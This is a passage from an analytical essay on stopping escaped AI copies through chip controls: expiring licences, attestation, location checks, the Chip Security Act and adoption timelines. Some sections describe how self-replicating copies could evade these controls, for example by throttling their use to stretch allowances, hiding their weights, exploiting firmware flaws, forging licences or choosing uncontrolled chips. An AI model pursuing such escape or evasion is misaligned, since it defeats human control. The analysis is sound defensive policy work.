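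Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Intel later updated its list of revoked keys to limit the use of fake reports from the researchers' demonstration, but a verifier that relies on an old copy of the list will still accept those reports. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors.

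AMD did release fixes in December 2025 for another weakness that requires physical access, even though it considered the attack outside the scope of its product, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Some weaknesses don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reported one that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports through the start-up software the host controls.

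The chipmakers' position makes sense for an ordinary data centre, where customers rely on the operator to keep strangers away from the servers. Chuang and colleagues object that many people use attestation because they don't want to trust the operator.

For escaped copies, the damage depends on who has physical access to the hardware. A copy that rents a machine from an honest provider can't open the server, so it would need an employee's help to get past an allow-list this way. Key release is more exposed because every operator that hosts the model has physical access to its own machines. A dishonest operator could use a false report to get the key and extract the unencrypted weights, and withdrawing the key would not get them back.

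The risk of a leak grows with the number of operators that hold the weights. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten operators and 63% with 100. A developer that wants to be able to recall its model should therefore send it to only a few operators.

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Some users of the technology are already introducing both measures. These help, but they again require trust in whoever runs the building.

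Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware used to enforce AI rules needs to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but doesn't have to make it impossible. That standard could be good enough for an allow-list, because inspectors who find an altered machine can switch it off. It is too weak for locked weights, because copies may already be running elsewhere by the time an inspector finds a broken seal. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that would erase the chip's keys as soon as it detected tampering, which could protect the weights if the detector worked every time.

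## How would a chip that needs a renewable licence stop an escaped copy?

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch for a chip is a licence that expires. An "off" signal is unreliable because whoever controls the machine also controls what reaches the chip. Someone next to the server can unplug the network cable, and an escaped copy with administrator rights can set a firewall to drop the message.

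An expiring licence works as a dead man's switch, because the chip runs only while it keeps receiving new permission. Blocking the renewal messages therefore stops the chip. The authoriser, meaning the regulator, manufacturer or group of governments that issues the licences, can also stop the chip by not renewing its licence, even without knowing where the chip is.

### Licences for smuggled chips

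The first detailed proposals dealt mainly with chip smuggling. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scheme called offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, an accelerator would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published the same month by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current licence, where the rules required one. Axios described the proposal as the "ultimate kill switch" for AI.

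RAND's limit of 1% of normal speed would ruin a large training run by making it take a hundred times as long, but it might not stop a small escaped copy. An H100 accelerator performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 1% is 10^13. A model with 9 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.8 × 10^10, for each fragment of text. The slowed chip could do the arithmetic for more than 500 fragments a second, and even a tenth of that is faster than anyone reads, so a licence meant to stop escaped copies has to halt the chip completely.

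Export controls can also tolerate more failures than a recall can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI chips should need periodic authorisation from the compute provider, and presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. Halving that number would be a success for export controls, whereas halving the number of escaped copies would only delay their growth by one doubling time.

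*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that some existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing a serial number, the identity of one chip and a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

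Recording used licences could be difficult on existing chips. One secure method is to burn a tiny fuse for each licence, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number whenever it needs permission.

The sealed second processor described earlier is part of a more ambitious design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described it in an *Interim Report* and expanded it the following year. The authorities could update flexHEG's rules, which might require a licence for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for any use of the chip.

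### Petrie's off-switch inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the control across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block takes over a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. The process works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip can't compute anything yet.
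2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip sends these numbers out, probably through its owner, to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the random number, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
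5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer calculate properly.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Petrie estimates that there would be 36 trillion past licences, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for each block over five years. Those inputs give 3.65 trillion, and the larger figure would fit chips with 10,000 blocks. The error makes no practical difference because a 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new number matches one from an old licence is about 1 in 10^26 with the corrected count and 1 in 10^25 with Petrie's.

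The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion, so

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Fitting them in could still be awkward, since Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout.

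The chip is hard to unlock because it has so many blocks. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, and has to disable 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The blocks also treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so taking over the server's software doesn't help. The key on the chip is public, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it.

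### When would the copies stop?

Suppose copies of an escaped AI are running on licensed accelerators, each licence lasts a day, and renewals are spread evenly around the clock. At noon on Monday, the authoriser starts refusing all renewals. Half the chips stop by midnight, and the last ones stop at noon on Tuesday. If the copies double every three days, their number would otherwise grow by 26% in that time, so the chips stop much faster than the copies spread. A copy that moves to another licensed chip can run for less than a day longer.

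Longer licences give the copies time to multiply first. If licences last P days, a fraction t ÷ P of the chips have stopped after t days, while the copies on the others keep spreading:

copies after t days = starting number × 2^(t ÷ T) × (1 − t ÷ P)

With 30-day licences and a doubling time of three days, the number of copies would peak around day 26 at 54 times the starting number, if there were enough free machines, and then fall to zero by day 30. By then the copies would have had many more chances to reach machines that need no licence, which includes nearly all machines today.

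In most cases the authoriser would deny renewal only to chips on which investigators had found a copy. Such a chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, which takes half the licence period on average. If the number of copies doubles every three days, the average copy has to stop within 4.3 days, so longer licences leave investigators less time to find each copy.

| Length of licence | Average wait after a refusal | Peak number of copies if all renewals stop | Time left to find the average copy if only known hosts lose their licences |
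|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | No growth | 4.3 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | No growth | 3.8 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1.15 times the starting number | 20 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 54 times the starting number | None |

If copies doubled every hour, even one-hour licences would leave investigators less than an hour to find each copy. Petrie and colleagues describe, for example, a flexHEG chip that stops unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months. That would be too slow even for copies that double every 30 days, because the average wait for the next update would be about 45 days, longer than the 43-day limit. The authorities could shorten the interval in a crisis, but each chip would switch to the shorter interval only at its next update.

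These figures are for a chip working at full speed. Petrie's 2025 design counts operations instead of hours, so a day's allowance lasts four days on a chip working at a quarter of that speed. Inference often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and a copy could also slow down on purpose. The 2024 firmware version counts clock cycles, which pass at a similar rate however busy the chip is, so its licences work more like ones with a fixed expiry date.

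### The licence covers the chip, whatever it is running

If a copy breaks into a university's server, the university will keep renewing the licences for its accelerators, and the copy will keep using them. An honest cloud provider will likewise keep renewing the licences for a machine that a copy rents. The authoriser licenses the chip without learning anything about the programs on it. Petrie's 2024 design does not distinguish between kinds of work, which keeps it simple to build.

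The authoriser can therefore stop an undiscovered copy only by refusing to license chips that show no sign of trouble. In an emergency, it might have to refuse all chips. Petrie suggests that regulators could withhold licences broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities.

Suppose there are a million licensed accelerators and 1,000 of them host copies. Stopping all of them would shut down 999 chips without copies for each one with a copy. At the $3 per chip an hour assumed earlier, a one-day shutdown would cost $72 million in lost rentals, and the harm to people who rely on the chips could be far greater. An authoriser would understandably want to be sure before doing this. If the decision took a week, copies that double every three days would become about five times as many.

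The copies could also come back, because their weights would still be on the servers' disks. Once an owner got a new licence, a copy could be running again within minutes. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to withhold the licence until the owner had wiped the server and reinstalled its software from a clean source. If owners missed ten of the 1,000 copies, those ten would grow back to 1,000 in 20 days.

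Regularly reinstalling servers could work without a general shutdown. Suppose owners reinstall every server once a week, on a rota, and the authoriser renews a server's licences only afterwards. A copy that lands on a random server would last 3.5 days on average, which is under the 4.3-day limit, so the population would shrink even if nobody found a copy. If each reinstallation took an hour, servers would lose 0.6% of their working time.

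Under a weekly rota, copies could still get almost a week on a server by choosing one that had just been reinstalled. They could also hide their weights among a customer's saved files, or get back in through the same security hole. Customers' jobs that take longer than a week would have to save their progress and resume. Still, Petrie's 2025 design suits this approach, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The authoriser can then ask at every restart what the machine is about to run.

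### Asking for an attestation report with each renewal

The authoriser could require remote attestation, in which the server sends a signed report of its start-up software with each licence request. The authoriser would then refuse any server whose software wasn't on an approved list. This would also help confirm that an owner had reinstalled the server.

The check could make refusals much more selective. In the example with a million accelerators, suppose that 99.9% of the honest chips pass and none of the chips hosting copies do. The authoriser would refuse about 1,000 honest chips along with the 1,000 that host copies. Owners of honest chips could appeal, and investigators could inspect all 2,000.

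However, some copies would pass, such as copies of an open-weight model running in an approved inference program. A report on how a server started also doesn't show whether an intruder broke in later, so the authoriser would have to require regular restarts.

Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. The authoriser would then license programs as well as chips, and would have to give all the approvals that an allow-list needs. Even then, Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip couldn't distinguish a search for weaknesses in a computer system by someone who intends to repair them from a search by someone who intends to exploit them.

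### Unlocking a few chips is enough

Petrie's main security goal is to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion. It might use lasers or sudden voltage changes to make a block skip its check, or edit the circuits with a beam of ions. Petrie's remedies include checking licences at random moments and putting the security circuits next to the circuits they control, so that any edit risks breaking the chip.

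An escaped copy needs far fewer chips than a large training run. If unlocking each chip cost $1 million, unlocking a cluster of 10,000 would cost $10 billion, ten times the project's budget. Unlocking the eight chips that a trillion-parameter model needs would cost $8 million, and a small model could run on one. A design that makes unlocking chips too expensive for a large training run could therefore still leave a few copies running.

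A copy can't alter a chip's circuits from inside a server, so it would need human helpers to do that. On an honest owner's machine, it is more likely to get round the licence through a flaw in the firmware. That matters most for the 2024 version, which relies on firmware throughout. A chip can block a return to firmware older than a set version, but if a later release has a flaw, the chip could keep running that release indefinitely. Forced updates would fix this unless the flaw lets the copy fake them.

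### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign licences for every chip with the matching public key. In Petrie's 2025 design, those chips would stay unlocked permanently because the public key is part of the circuit. In the firmware version, an update could replace the key, but a thief would have good reason not to install it.

The private key would also be in constant use. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, all renewing daily, would need 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second. Computers can handle that, but the key couldn't be stored offline. Petrie recommends keeping it in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. An intruder who took over the server that sends requests to those devices might still get them to sign licences.

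Requiring signatures from several independent organisations would help, because the intruder would have to break into more than one. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. If the copies were spread evenly across the batches and the authoriser stopped the other 95% of chips, a population that doubles every three days would need 13 days to recover. That delay would be useful, but copies could keep running on the unlocked chips.

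Destroying the private key could do as much damage as stealing it. Without the key, nobody could renew a licence, and every chip with the matching public key would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes accidental loss less likely but gives thieves another target.

### When licences can't get through

A cut cable would eventually shut down a legitimate data centre, because its chips could not renew their licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore the connection. If copies double every three days, the range of workable licence lengths is fairly narrow. A licence of one to three days would outlast many outages and still stop copies soon enough, while a weekly one would leave investigators only 20 hours.

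A longer licence doesn't help after a power cut, because each chip restarts with an allowance of zero. If a storm took out both the power and the network, a data centre could get its power back but be unable to compute until new licences arrived. Petrie proposes satellite links as a backup, or physically carrying the licences in on a storage device. The files are small enough for either method. With 10,000 blocks, a chip's random numbers take up 160 kilobytes.

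Even that much outgoing data could worry operators who keep a data centre disconnected for security. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard couldn't easily tell whether someone had hidden a secret among them.

### What if someone can forge the signatures?

Using thousands of blocks adds no protection if the same mathematical weakness lets someone forge licences for all of them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards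 by the first half of 2027.

Petrie's main design checks licences with ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. It isn't publicly known whether the discoveries affect ECDSA. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people had believed, based on a list in an advisory that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December. Hurst is less confident, because the agency had already recommended larger curves in earlier guidance. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

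If ECDSA failed, a website could switch to another algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability to switch as the real measure of readiness. Petrie's blocks don't have it, because the factory fixes both the public key and the signature-checking circuit when it makes the chip. This protects them from tampering, but the only full repair after such a failure would be to replace the chips. Using a different key for each batch wouldn't help if an attacker could work out any private key from its public key.

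An escaped AI might forge its own licences. If AI models helped find these weaknesses, an escaped copy of a similarly capable model might find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards against this kind of use, but safeguards that depend on the developer's servers wouldn't restrain a copy running elsewhere.

Petrie anticipated the general problem and recommended putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and ideally some that use no cryptography.

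| Type of block | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random number and ECDSA signature | Elliptic-curve mathematics | Someone finds a way to forge signatures |
| Random number and quantum-resistant signature | Newer mathematics | Someone finds a flaw that reviewers missed |
| Counter instead of a random number | Permanent memory on the chip | Someone interferes with the voltage supply that writes the memory |
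| Secret key shared with the authoriser | Secrecy of the key | Someone extracts it from the chip or steals the authoriser's list |
| Long list of secret bits, with no cryptography | Secrecy of the list | Someone learns enough bits to guess the rest |

The last type works like a very long password that the authoriser reveals a little at a time. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits and requires a random 50 of them before it renews its allowance. After 100 licences, the authoriser has revealed at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who has recorded them all will know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25, which takes around 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

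Petrie would have the secret-bit blocks renew monthly instead of daily so that the list doesn't run out. If every signature method failed, the blocks would still stop a chip, but that could take 30 days. If copies doubled every three days, that would be long enough for the 54-fold growth in the earlier example. The blocks are therefore a good last defence against a smuggler, but too slow to be much use against copies that spread quickly.

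The chip has room for bigger blocks. If a quantum-resistant block needed ten times as many transistors as an ECDSA block, 1,000 of them would take up another 0.5% of an H100. Mixing designs forces an attacker to defeat every type of block, but an honest owner also needs every type to work. This loss of reliability is a bigger drawback than the extra space. If four independent licensing systems were each available 99.9% of the time, all four would be available only 99.6% of the time. Without any reserve of allowance, the owner would lose about a day and a half of work each year, compared with about nine hours for a single system.

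### Who gets to refuse a licence?

The authoriser could shut down a company's or a country's chips by not renewing their licences. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because many governments would not accept another government having that power over their chips. *CNAS (2024)* distinguishes desirable hardware controls from undesirable ones. It gives Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a control that puts the customer's security and privacy first.

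Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share the decision. If nine governments all had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing. That would make a shutdown quick to start, but it would also give each government a very powerful threat to use in other disputes. If only six of the nine had to sign, four would have to refuse at about the same time to stop the chips. An attacker could then forge licences with six stolen keys instead of nine.

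They also propose a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would let a chip with a lapsed licence still run the permanently allowed workloads or work in a small cluster. They describe a future in which most inference chips operate this way and only developers apply for full licences. A government could then do much less harm by refusing a licence, but an escaped copy of an approved open-weight model could keep running after every licence had expired.

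## Which chip controls exist now, and how soon could they cover most chips?

The big accelerator makers do not appear to sell chips that need an operating licence. The nearest thing NVIDIA offers is Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show the owner of a data centre roughly where its chips are but can't switch them off. A bill that Congress seems likely to pass soon also deals with locating chips, not stopping them.

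| Control | Status in December 2026 | Can it locate a chip? | Can it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on H100 and Blackwell accelerators | On sale | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Running on more than 100,000 GPUs | Roughly | No |
| Compulsory Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the US | Announced | Roughly | No |
| Location checks or audits for exported chips | In a bill before Congress | Yes | No |
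| Licences added by a firmware update | Design only | No | Yes |
| Licensing circuits, or a sealed second processor | Design only | Possibly | Yes |

Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use get the top grade, "currently deployable". On-chip counting of operations, which many licensing schemes need, still requires research and development. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and the same is true of those a recall would need most.

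### What NVIDIA sells and what it has promised

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers to report on their GPUs' health and performance. It can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting. An NVIDIA official said when the program was announced that it would estimate location from the delay in exchanging messages with the company's servers. NVIDIA also said that the program only reads data and can't change how a GPU works.

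On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the program to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the export-control bureau BIS. The company said the program already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small number compared with the millions it sells each year. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, and it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

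The new requirement doesn't cover American neoclouds, where an escaped copy could rent or hijack a machine just as easily. Fleet Intelligence is also ordinary software on the customer's server, so an intruder with administrator rights could stop it. The customer might notice that a GPU had stopped reporting, but the chip would keep working.

NVIDIA has publicly opposed anything stronger. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over fears that its chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them. Days later, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and hostile governments, but he did not object to monitoring software that customers knowingly install.

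The danger is real, as it is with stolen licensing keys, but software that the customer controls is a poor substitute when an AI copy has taken over the customer's server.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the November announcement. Senators from both parties questioned him about advanced chips reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Smuggling explains why the controls closest to use are for exported chips, but an escaped copy could be running on a chip that has never been exported.

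### How a reply time limits where a chip can be

Location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. As in attestation, the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and calculates how far away the chip could be.

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

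Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within 200 × 5 = 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per ms, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.

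A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark but can't speed it up. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little, since the chip could be far away or nearby on a slow connection. To show that a chip is in a permitted country, the owner has to let it reply quickly enough to a landmark in or near that country.

How quickly a chip must reply to show that it is outside mainland China depends on where the landmark server is. No part of mainland China is within 1,000 km of Singapore, but Beijing is within that distance of Seoul. A chip would have to reply to a landmark in Seoul within about 3 ms, which corresponds to 300 km by fibre.

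An ordinary computer placed near the landmark can't answer on the chip's behalf, because it doesn't have the chip's key. But if someone extracted the key or found a way to forge the signature, the computer could answer for a chip anywhere in the world. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December could matter here too, if they affect the signatures the chips use.

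### What a location check misses

A location check can detect smuggling because smugglers move chips, but it can't detect an escaped copy, which moves as a file from one chip to another. If a copy breaks into a server in Frankfurt, the chips there stay where they were and still pass the check, which doesn't show what a chip is running or who authorised it.

Location data could still help investigators reach a copy they have already found. The internet address they start from may belong to a relay in another country. If they can also learn the chip's identity, for example from an attestation report the copy sent to someone, a register of chips could tell them who owns it and which country's police to call. They would rely mainly on the register, because location data that only places the chip within a circle 1,000 km in radius leaves far too large an area to search for a building.

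A register could also show how many chips are unaccounted for, and so roughly how much hardware a takedown might not reach, but not how many AI copies were running on it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch smuggled chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

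The text allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. On-site audits, inventories, statements from the company and location pings are all possible, and a single method is enough. The Commerce Department chooses among them.

The Act does not require any ability to disable a chip. The Commerce Department could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, conceivably including one that disables chips, but the committee's text doesn't oblige it to require any of them.

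| Step in the committee's text | Time allowed | Latest date if the Act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failures and tampering | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess enhanced mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require enhanced mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 more years | December 2030 |

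The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism and one year for the assessment. Rehman, who has no legal background, blames the longer deadlines on pressure from industry. The longer deadlines are maximums, so the department could act sooner.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. A data centre owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random. Random visits would help against smuggling but would do little against escaped copies, because an inspector who counts the chips in a rack can't see which programs they are running.

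Under the reporting rule, companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was legally held after a reasonable time for repairs. They would also have to report attempts to tamper with the mechanism. If there were a million exported chips and one in a thousand failed its check in a given week, BIS could get up to 1,000 reports, many of them about faulty network connections. None of the reports would reveal an AI copy running on a chip that passed its check.

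The committee's text would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This record might be the most useful part of the Act for a recall.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him during technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

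The industry's objection is a weak argument against the bill as a whole, because the bill accepts on-site audits, which are feasible. The objection is stronger against pings, because nobody has shown that a ping system works on millions of chips when some of the owners are trying to cheat. Foster's account is secondhand, but it fits well with NVIDIA's decision less than three weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

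Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This is much closer to the operating licences that could stop an escaped copy. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the licences expired, since a check made only when a chip connects wouldn't stop one that was already running.

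### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act's best route into law is the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, and his was the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). According to reports on 4 December, the defence package was still days from release, so its deadlines could differ from those in the committee's text.

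The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two measures, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Both could reduce the number of powerful accelerators in places where an American takedown request might have little effect, but neither would add a control to the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged", which again concerns the chips' location.

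### How quickly would controlled chips take over?

Suppose that from a certain date every new accelerator in the world has a working control, such as an expiring licence. Older accelerators never get one, and their owners keep them all running. If the world's total AI compute grows k-fold each year, then after t years

share of compute without the control = 1 ÷ k^t

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Its early 2026 estimate, which covers all major chip designers since 2022, is about 3.3-fold a year.

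| Years after every new chip has the control | Compute without it at 2.3-fold growth | Compute without it at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Even if nobody replaced an old chip, controlled chips would provide most of the world's compute within 10 months at the slower rate and within seven at the faster one. This is a strong argument for starting early.

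However, the number of chips matters as well as their total speed, because copies need chips to run on. New chips are faster than old ones, so uncontrolled chips make up a larger share of all chips than of total compute. If the average chip became 40% faster each year, 2.3-fold annual growth in compute would mean only 1.64-fold growth in the number of chips. After three years, 23% of chips would still have no controls, although they would provide only 8% of the compute.

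The formula also assumes the rule covers every new chip, but the Chip Security Act's mechanisms would apply only to chips that companies send to or move within foreign countries. If half of new compute stayed in the United States, 54% of the world's compute would have no mechanism after three years, and that share would never fall below 50%. Chips from makers outside American control would raise the share further.

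### Adding the time to design the chips

Nobody has built full on-chip controls yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the controls would need another four years to spread widely enough. If development began in January 2027, the first controlled chips would arrive between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031, and the controls would be widespread enough between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

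The coverage formula gives somewhat earlier dates if every new chip has the control from the first day. At 2.3-fold growth, controlled chips would provide half of all compute between spring 2029 and late 2031, and 90% between spring 2031 and autumn 2033. At 3.3-fold growth, they could provide 90% by mid-2030 if development took only 18 months. In practice, product lines can't all switch at once, and no law yet requires anyone to begin the switch.

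Delay also leaves more chips without the control. If the world's compute grows 2.3-fold a year, it would be 3.5 times today's level after 18 months spent developing the control, or 28 times after four years, and all of it would be on chips without the control. The percentages in the table would be the same in both cases, because later growth would dilute the larger stock just as quickly.

### Why a small share of old chips is still a lot of chips

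The uncontrolled share falls as the total grows, but the old chips remain. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At eight H100s per copy, that could host almost 1.9 million copies of a trillion-parameter model, even if it later made up only 3% of the world's compute. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, the copies would fill it in about two months if they could get into all of it.

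Owners retire old chips, but if they scrapped 20% of them a year, about half would be left after three years, still enough to run nearly a million large copies. Many owners sell their old servers instead of scrapping them, and the buyers may have weaker security or less contact with the manufacturer.

The effect on a recall is easy to calculate if copies are spread in proportion to compute. Suppose that t years after the control arrives, the authorities stop every chip that has it. The copies on older chips survive and grow back to the original number in

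regrowth time = T × t × log2(k)

where T is the doubling time. With a T of three days and 2.3-fold growth, each year of new chips adds only 3.6 days. After three years, a perfect shutdown of every controlled chip would delay the copies by 11 days. At 3.3-fold growth it would delay them by 16. If the copies preferred chips without the control, the delay would be shorter still.

### Firmware now or hardware later?

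A firmware update could reach chips already in data centres. It needs no new factory designs, and a manufacturer could plausibly write, test and release one in months instead of years. Petrie's simpler licensing scheme, which counts clock cycles, might work on some existing chips through a firmware update.

Existing accelerators contain some of the parts that chip controls need. According to Ansari, an H100 has counters that track its calculations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. An earlier RAND analysis suggested adapting these counters by adding logic that would set a maximum according to a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against cheating, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

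New hardware can put the control where neither the owner nor the firmware can easily change it. A sealed second processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but if an attacker defeats it, nothing else enforces the rules. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the second processor's checks would slow the AI chip. Ansari suggests using adapted counters soon, for providers that cooperate, and sealed processors later, where governments need stronger assurance.

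I expect owners' refusal to install new firmware to be as big a problem for stopping escaped copies as weak firmware security. An owner has little reason to install an update whose only new feature lets someone else stop the chip. NVIDIA could withhold later drivers from owners who refused, but someone running inference on a model that already works may not need new drivers for years. Cloud providers could do more by requiring an attestation report that shows the new firmware version before renting out a machine.

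Even partial adoption of a firmware update would help, because it would add controls to old chips that new hardware can't reach. In the earlier example, chips without the control provide 8% of compute after three years. If an update had added a working control to four fifths of those chips, the rest would provide only 1.6% of compute, and a perfect shutdown would delay the copies by about 18 days instead of 11. The update would also have been available during the years when the new chips were still being designed.

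## What can be done about copies on consumer hardware?

A copy running on a gaming computer or a television box has no cloud account to suspend, and most proposed chip rules don't cover its hardware. That leaves the device's owner, the manufacturer and the household's internet provider to stop it, but the owner probably doesn't know it is there. For now, the best protection is that small devices can run only small models, which still have trouble copying themselves.

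### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

No small model could yet do the whole job, so Zhou and Freeman tested its parts separately. A Chinese-language account, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives the most detail on their methods.

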